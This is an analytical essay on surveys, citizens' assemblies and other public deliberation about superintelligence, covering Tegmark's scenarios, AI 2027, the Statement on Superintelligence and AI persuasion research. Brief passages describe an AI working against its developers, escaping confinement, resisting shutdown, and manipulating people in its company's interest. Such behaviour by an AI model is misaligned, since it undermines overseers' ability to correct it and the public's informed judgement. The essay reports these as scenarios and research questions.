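
*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) invited anyone interested to answer questions based on *Life 3.0* in August 2017, the month the book appeared. It asked people whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, what a future civilisation should strive for and which of the twelve worlds they preferred. The institute continued to update the results, and a later, undated version reports 14,866 respondents.

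In his TED talk, Tegmark described the results of an unnamed "opinion poll" whose questions match the survey's. Most people wanted superintelligence. They agreed most strongly that life should spread into the cosmos, and much less about who or what should be in charge, with some wanting only machines in control. He found "total disagreement" about the role of humans.

These results can't tell us what the public wants, because the respondents chose to take part. Suppose that only 30% of the public want superintelligence, but that those who do are five times as likely to answer a survey about it. The share of respondents who want it would then be

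(0.3 × 5) / (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1) = 68%

With 14,866 respondents, random error is less than one percentage point. Self-selection error in this example is 38 points, and more respondents would not reduce it. The wording may also have affected the answers. Before being asked whether they wanted superintelligence, respondents first read that everything we love about civilisation is arguably the product of intelligence, and then read about the fear of losing control.

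A self-selected survey can still show that some people hold a view. Some respondents want machines alone to be in charge, which is interesting even if a few of them were joking. The survey can also show that people interested in the subject disagree about the role of humans, so reading more about it may not produce agreement.

Other self-selected polls have the same weakness. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports a poll of the site's readers on whether AI should be allowed to reach superintelligence. According to its headline, readers think it is too late to stop AI, the passive attitude Tegmark wrote his book to discourage.

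### What representative surveys found

The Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans in June 2018, within about a year of the book's publication. *High-level machine intelligence* (2019) reports that 31% supported developing machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person, while 27% were opposed and the rest were neutral or unsure. Support was well below the majority Tegmark reported, though the two surveys covered different levels of AI.

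More recent polls show much more opposition. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports that 64% thought nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and just 5% supported the status quo. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so it had a reason to want this result, but another poll found something similar. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that 63% of voters agreed that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know.

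Tegmark's institute has reported both that most people want superintelligence and that most people don't want anyone to build it yet. These findings are compatible because the first survey asked what future people want, while the second asked about a condition for building superintelligence. A person can hope it exists one day and still oppose building it before anyone can control it.

Answers can also depend on which term a survey uses. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), based on a nationally representative American survey, found widespread support for slowing advanced AI. Excluding people who said never, the median forecast in 2023 was that AGI would arrive in two years and human-level AI in five, though researchers often use the two terms interchangeably. The choice of term could also change how many people say they want the technology.

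None of these polls asked people to compare whole futures. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) came closer. It asked members of the public and academic AI experts to each rate a random 15 of 71 one-sentence scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". These ratings can show which features of a future people like, while a choice between whole futures can hide this, since someone who picks the benevolent dictator might want its medicine but dislike its surveillance. But the public answered in German and the experts in English, so some of the differences between the two groups may be due to language or nationality.

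### What twelve endings leave out

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, even though the chance of two events both happening can't exceed the chance of either one.

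Readers can easily make the same mistake with Tegmark's scenarios. "An AI runs the world" must be at least as likely as "an AI runs the world and divides it into sectors", but the second is easier to picture. Kirkus Reviews thought that many of the book's scenarios read like science fiction. Pinker has said of AI in general that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. Tegmark doesn't claim otherwise. When his interviewer asked whether some of the twelve scenarios were more probable than others, he talked about which problems to tackle first and gave no ranking.

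A favourite ending is also a poor guide to what people should do now, because it leaves out the risk of trying to reach that ending. Suppose somebody values the libertarian utopia at 100, the gatekeeper at 60 and the conquerors at 0. If a failed attempt at the utopia would end with the conquerors, she should prefer a reliable gatekeeper unless the attempt has more than a 60% chance of success. The survey would record her as a supporter of the utopia either way. Tegmark does discuss paths in an earlier chapter, where he argues that a fast rise in AI capability makes it easier for one power to take over the world, and that a slow one makes many competing powers more likely. But short summaries of the book and a survey about endings leave that out.

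The twelve scenarios are also too neatly separated. One country might keep an enslaved god while another obeyed a benevolent dictator, or one scenario might turn into another when a confined AI escaped. Gradual disempowerment, in which elected leaders keep their offices but lose their influence, doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Tegmark himself suggested a mixture in the TED talk, saying that with friendly AI, people could build pious societies, hedonistic ones and many others, and everyone could choose where to live. Something would still have to stop these societies from attacking one another and make sure that people could leave. If an AI did this, the mixture would closely resemble the benevolent dictator's sectors. People could do it instead, but they would need a lasting treaty.

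### *Deep Utopia* and *AI 2027*

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines one kind of future in much more depth. He assumes that everything has gone well and that technology can do whatever is physically possible, then asks what people would have left to do. Besides losing their jobs, people would not need to exercise if a drug had the same effect, or shop if an AI could predict what they would like better than they could, and a robot might be better at bringing up their children. Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also invent purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only clubs.

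Such a book assumes a good outcome, so it can't help anyone judge how likely one is. It can help people work out what they would value if they no longer needed anything. That affects how much risk they should accept, because someone who decides a life without necessary work would be empty has less to gain from superintelligence.

By contrast, *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, tells a story month by month, and each event causes later ones. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research, China steals one of its models, and the company's researchers find evidence that a later model is working against them. Somebody leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other it slows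 down and people survive.

Unlike Tegmark's protector god scenario, *AI 2027* gives dates that can be checked against events. In the story, AI makes the company's research 50% faster by early 2026. Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's research in August 2026 implies a gain of very roughly 35%, so real progress seems to be somewhat behind this part of the story.

A story this detailed is very unlikely to come true in full. If six main steps each had a 70% chance of happening, given the ones before, the chance of all six happening would be about 12%. But a reader can learn from one step without believing the whole story. The theft, for instance, is a reason to improve security even if nothing else in the story happens.

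It also helps to read the two kinds of scenario together because the better ending of *AI 2027* is close to Tegmark's enslaved god. In that ending, a small committee of officials and executives controls an obedient superintelligence. Whether this is a happy ending depends on how the committee uses its power and whether anyone else could take that power away.

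## Can public deliberation change what happens?

Most people polled about superintelligence had probably thought little about it. Public deliberation gives people evidence and time for discussion before they answer. Organisers usually invite a random sample of the population, give them balanced briefing material, let them question experts, and then ask for their judgement.

Public deliberation could matter in four ways. It can show what people want once they know more about a subject. It can make a decision legitimate, so that people who dislike the result still accept it. It can reveal which facts opponents disagree about, and therefore which research would help. It can also give politicians enough support to do something they would not risk alone.

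Polls and petitions do less than citizens' assemblies. A poll can reach far more people than an assembly, but it records opinions that an hour's reading might change. A petition shows only that its signers agree with it. A British petition for a national citizens' assembly on AI closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Very few Britons can have heard of the petition, so the low count is hardly evidence that they oppose an assembly.

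### Opinions before and after

In November 2025, the Swiss technical university EPFL and the University of Geneva ran a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains how they chose the 40 members. They wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents, of whom 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 were willing to take part for four days over two weekends. A weighted lottery among these volunteers produced a group that roughly matched the region in age, sex, education and political views. The lottery corrected some biases, such as the volunteers' higher level of education, but not other differences between the one in forty residents who volunteered and the rest.

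The members heard from researchers and two national politicians, chose five issues and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by people. In an exit survey, they reported a more favourable view of AI, on average, than they had at the start. The study had no control group, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from the discussions.

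The members also rated the organisers as highly neutral. But the main speaker came from the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly and helped pay for it. One proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research at EPFL and other universities. This could have happened without anyone acting improperly, because people who spend four days learning about AI from a university may well come to value university research.

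In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than were worried about job losses. In their opening message, the members ask for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions by themselves, but their 20 proposals don't include a way to impose those limits. The assembly had no power to bind anyone, and its organisers describe the proposals as "a working basis" for politicians and academics.

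The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a larger format called Deliberative Polling, in which people answer the same questions before and after discussing a subject. In November 2025, it brought 503 people from the United States and India together online to discuss AI agents. Outside academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing material for balance, according to the lab's *People Shaping AI*. The participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medicine or money. They were more open to these uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finalising anything.

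Six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Cohere, took part in the project. A Cohere executive said the results underlined the importance of the company's existing priorities, and a Meta executive praised public feedback in general. Neither named a product that their company would change. Stanford has run other forums with Meta. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* covers chatbots, and its *AI Wearables* covers wearable devices and reports a sample of 550 people. These discussions can improve products that companies already intend to sell, but a company that wants to build superintelligence has much less reason to sponsor a discussion of whether anyone should build it.

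Learning more about AI does not always change opinions in the same direction. Stanford CDDRL reports that in an experiment with a control group, by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, people became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after they learned about specific uses. People became more worried at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then spent much longer answering counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience.

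*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares surveys that 89 people completed before and after a public talk. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The median exaggerates the change because people had to choose between broad ranges, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them.

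The audience had chosen to attend a talk about human extinction, only about half of it completed both surveys, and Soares helped write the study of his own talk. But views changed most among newcomers, who would make up most of a group selected by random lottery.

That raises the worry that an assembly would adopt the views of whoever addressed it. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites research finding that randomly selected assemblies can overcome polarisation and are not easily manipulated by how elites frame a question. But some of the best-known assemblies discussed abortion or climate change, subjects on which most people already had views. Organisers could test the effect of speakers on superintelligence by splitting a random sample in two and giving each half a different lead speaker. If the halves reached opposite conclusions, the result would reflect the speakers' influence more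 than the public's views.

### Finding out what the dispute is about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 people who were not, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the typical worried participant.

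The two groups hardly changed their forecasts. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

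Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they had not misunderstood one another. Their main disagreement was not about the next few years either. The institute asked them to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI systems that could operate by themselves and resist attempts to shut them down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between two typical opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

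The deeper disagreement was about how the world works. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity by causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being.

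A government that waits for these experts to agree may therefore wait past 2030. But it may not need them to, because people can sometimes agree on a policy without ever agreeing on how likely the danger is. Some sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one argued that a 1% chance of most people dying deserves the same response as a 25% chance.

Researchers who run joint experiments with their critics have slightly more success at changing minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of those who had done so said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Such experiments produce new evidence, whereas participants in the 2023 debate mostly had to argue about evidence both sides already knew.

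Larger groups can use the Delphi method, in which people answer questions, read one another's comments and then revise their answers. Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI* describes an online survey of this kind that anybody could join. Its organiser selected comments for their quality rather than counting opinions. One participant argued that halting AI would make it more dangerous, because AI would eventually arrive at full power without the safety lessons from weaker systems. Such a comment gives those who favour a pause a specific claim to answer, although it does not show how many people agree.

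### What governments do with the answer

Ireland has the best record of turning deliberation into law. Its parliament asked 99 randomly selected citizens for advice on the country's constitutional ban on abortion, a subject that politicians had avoided for years. After five weekends of discussion in 2016 and 2017, the citizens recommended changing the ban. In a 2018 referendum, two thirds of voters chose to remove it.

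A similar exercise in France achieved less. In 2020, after nine months of work, 150 citizens presented 149 proposals on climate change. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. The French government could choose which proposals to keep, whereas Irish voters had the final say because Ireland can't change its constitution without a referendum.

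Ireland has been slower to consult its citizens about AI. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that a jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 and asked for strong laws on AI in healthcare. The parliamentary committee on AI then recommended a full citizens' assembly in its first interim report, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the committee repeated the request in June 2026.

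In 2024, Colorado passed an act to regulate algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a home or medical care. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a Deliberative Poll on the act in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. Another 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans formed control groups, which can show how opinions would have changed without the discussions.

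By the time of the poll, industry had criticised the act and attempts to amend it had stalled, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The governor had called a special session of the legislature two months earlier. A working group that included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce later agreed unanimously on a replacement, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The Colorado General Assembly then passed a law that exempts, among other things, tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. Business helped draft the new rules directly, while the poll's 254 participants could only offer advice.

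### Asilomar and the GM crop debate

In July 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. The following February, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and to put off the most dangerous work. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health issued rules based largely on their conclusions. The agency relaxed the rules over the following years as evidence grew that most of the work was safe.

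The Asilomar discussion changed policy because its participants could carry out what they agreed. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many relied on one public funder, which could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. There was also much less money to be made from breaking them than there is in AI today. But Asilomar was a meeting of experts, not a public deliberation, and the organisers left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda.

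Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, helped set the rules for recombinant DNA research when Harvard planned a new laboratory there. In 1976, the city council stopped the riskier experiments for several months and asked a board of local residents to study them. The residents questioned scientists on both sides, then recommended allowing the work with some precautions beyond the national rules. The council made their recommendations law in 1977. It could do so because the laboratories were in Cambridge and had to obey its laws. An AI company that can move its work to another state could avoid such a law.

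In the summer of 2003, Britain held an official public debate on genetically modified (GM) crops, called *GM Nation?*, before deciding whether farmers could grow them commercially. It included hundreds of public meetings, and about 37,000 people returned feedback forms. More than half said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. Because these people had chosen to take part, the organisers also recruited 77 others who had not been involved in the issue and asked them to study it for two weeks. The recruits were less hostile at first, but grew more worried about the risks as they learned more.

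The government did not do what most participants wanted. In March 2004, it refused to ban GM crops in general and approved one type of maize in principle, with conditions. It opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape the way farmers had in trials, where their use of weedkiller on those crops had harmed wildlife. Three weeks later, the maize's manufacturer, Bayer, dropped its plans for the crop and blamed the conditions.

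The trials explain the decision on beet and rape better than the debate does. Public opposition had more influence through the market. Supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own products, so farmers had little reason to grow maize that nobody wanted to buy. People can't protect themselves from a superintelligence this way, because refusing to buy a company's products doesn't remove the danger if the company has other customers and the risk falls on everyone.

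### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should not lift until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably. When announcing the statement, the institute complained that companies were pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without broad public consent.

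The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the statement on the first day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported over 50,000, including those of five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Meghan, Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. People who agree about little else signed the statement, so a politician who supports it has allies in both parties. But the signatories are about 0.0006% of the world's population and chose to sign, so their number doesn't show how widely the public shares their view.

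The institute's own poll is better evidence of public opinion. In it, 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence held back until it was safe, and only 5% supported the status quo. A comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the Statement, describes that status quo as "fast, unregulated development". Few people would choose an option with that label, even if they opposed a ban.

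Brevity helped the Statement attract signatures, but it also hides disagreements. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that the institute proposed in 2023. Yet the Statement also says when the ban should end. Someone who never wants superintelligence and someone who expects a safe one in five years could both sign it, but they would disagree as soon as a government tried to write the law.

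Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a related criticism when he debated Tegmark on Liron Shapira's podcast in November 2025. He thinks superintelligence is too vague a target for a ban, and that a law broad enough to catch it might also stop useful systems. Tegmark replied that governments already regulate medicines without predicting every harm, by requiring drug companies to show that their products are safe enough before selling them. He thinks AI companies should have to do the same. This answers the objection about vagueness fairly well, because a regulator could set a standard for evidence without defining superintelligence exactly. The comparison with medicines is less useful as a guide to testing, since a drug trial endangers a few volunteers and a trial of a superintelligence might endanger everyone.

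The companies did not stop. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, public opinion was not one of his two main reasons.

### What would count as strong public support?

The Statement does not say whose support is necessary. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even if all of them wanted superintelligence, they could not consent for everyone else at risk. Measuring worldwide support would need large samples in many countries. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries, an average of only 16 per country, and does not claim that the sample is representative.

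Somebody also has to decide how to count people who are unsure. Suppose 45% of people want to allow an AI system, 30% want to forbid it and 25% don't know. Supporters have a clear lead among people with an opinion, but they are still a minority overall. Since the Statement requires strong support before anyone builds a superintelligence, it seems natural to count uncertainty as a reason to wait.

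The wording of the question matters even more. Most people would probably support a superintelligence that was certain to be safe, but experts disagree about whether any system would be. A fair question would describe a specific system, the evidence about its safety, who would control it, and what would happen if people said no. Few people could answer such a question well without hearing from both sides, which is a reason to use deliberation instead of an ordinary poll.

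Deliberation brings a problem of its own, because assemblies are small. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p supports a proposal, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose the law required the support of two thirds of the public. To be confident that support was at least that high, organisers would need about 69% support in a sample of 2,000, 73% in a sample of 200, or 80% in a sample of 40. The actual thresholds would be higher, because people who discuss a question together influence one another, so their answers are not independent.

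To test public deliberation, organisers in many countries could give random samples of the public the same evidence, approved by both supporters and opponents, compare them with control groups, and repeat the exercise a year later to see whether opinions had lasted. Legislatures or referendums would still have to make the decision, because a sample can show what the public would think given the same evidence but has no authority to consent on its behalf.

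### Can deliberation keep up with AI?

Deliberation is slow. The Swiss assembly first met in November 2025, and its report appeared in February 2026. At the rate METR estimated, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would have roughly doubled in that time. Ireland's assembly on abortion first met about a year and a half before the referendum, and an intelligence explosion could leave less time than that for a decision.

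Governments can avoid some of the delay by consulting the public early. An assembly could decide now what should happen if, for example, AI began to do most AI research, just as companies try to choose their safeguards before a test shows danger. A standing panel that already understood the subject could meet within days of an incident. The members might change their minds when the event happened, but they would have earlier work to build on.

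AI could also do some of the deliberating. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that interview a person and then represent that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The researchers, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, asked 746 people to help divide a budget between AI safety priorities. There were three ways to take part: joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent, or giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone.

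Most people preferred to take part themselves, and they liked the single AI system least. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between that system and taking part, and 82% of the gap in fairness. But the people who took part themselves talked only to AI agents playing invented citizens, so the study can't show whether agents are a good substitute for people deliberating with each other.

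A separate test with simulated people found, across 5,947 discussions, that some agents had an unfair advantage. An agent had more influence on the final budget if its instructions told it to write longer messages or cooperate less, and if it spoke later. The choice of AI model also affected its influence. Somebody who knew this, or could pay for a better model, would get more than an equal say. In earlier trials, the agents wrote policies in ordinary language and agreed at the first opportunity every time, which is a poor sign in a process meant to represent people who disagree. The researchers switched to dividing a budget partly because it forced the agents to disagree.

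Someone would have to set the rules for such agents and check that they represent people faithfully. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

### AI that persuades

People might also deliberate in person and still reach conclusions that an AI system had chosen for them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, found that the methods that made AI more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate.

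Telling people that they are talking to an AI may not protect them from being persuaded by it. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, participants who debated an AI correctly identified it about three times out of four. Participants overall moved further towards their opponent's view when they believed the opponent was an AI than when they believed the opponent was a person. This is only a correlation, and people may have been more willing to say they had debated an AI after losing the argument.

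Small assemblies are an especially easy target. If 18 of 40 members support a proposal, a lobbyist has to convert only three more to create a majority. In a referendum with 30 million voters and the same level of support, the lobbyist would have to convert more than 1.5 million. Organisers can make this harder by keeping members' names secret and having them meet in person. The Swiss members deliberated without AI, but they had almost two weeks at home between their two weekends, with access to the same chatbots as everyone else.

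Persuasive AI can also help people think better. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conversations in which AI presented evidence against a person's conspiracy theory lastingly weakened their belief in it. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose distinguishing good influence from bad by comparing how an AI changes people's views with how deliberative polls change them. If both move opinion in the same direction, the AI is probably informing people rather than manipulating them. The comparison will become less useful if participants in future polls learn most of what they know from AI.

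The threat is greatest when the subject is AI itself, because the companies that provide the most persuasive systems would gain or lose from the result. A model might learn from its training to defend its company's interests, even if the company never instructed it to. An assembly on superintelligence could reduce this threat by using models from several companies, publishing all the output the members received, and asking critics to look for bias.

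### Who chose the question?

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, has a more basic objection. In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he argues that talk of superintelligence serves the people building it. It makes a few companies seem to control humanity's future, and it draws attention away from harm that AI already does through surveillance, discrimination and poorly paid work. On this view, people who publicly discuss how to live with superintelligence have already accepted the companies' story.

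O'Sullivan's argument does not show that the danger is imaginary, because a claim can help a company and still be true. Not every warning helps the companies, either, since the Statement asks governments to forbid what several companies are trying to build. People can also worry about present and future harms together. But he is right that whoever chooses the question has a great deal of power. An assembly asked to choose between Tegmark's twelve worlds can pick one without superintelligence, but an assembly asked how to share the benefits of superintelligence can't reject it.

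The Swiss members were free to choose their own issues and mostly chose current ones, such as jobs, copyright and cybercrime. O'Sullivan could take this as evidence that ordinary people care more about those problems. The choice may also reflect what the experts told them, since people rarely write proposals about a danger that nobody has explained. Organisers could allow for both possibilities by inviting critics such as O'Sullivan to speak alongside people such as Soares, and by leaving members free to decide that superintelligence does not deserve their time.
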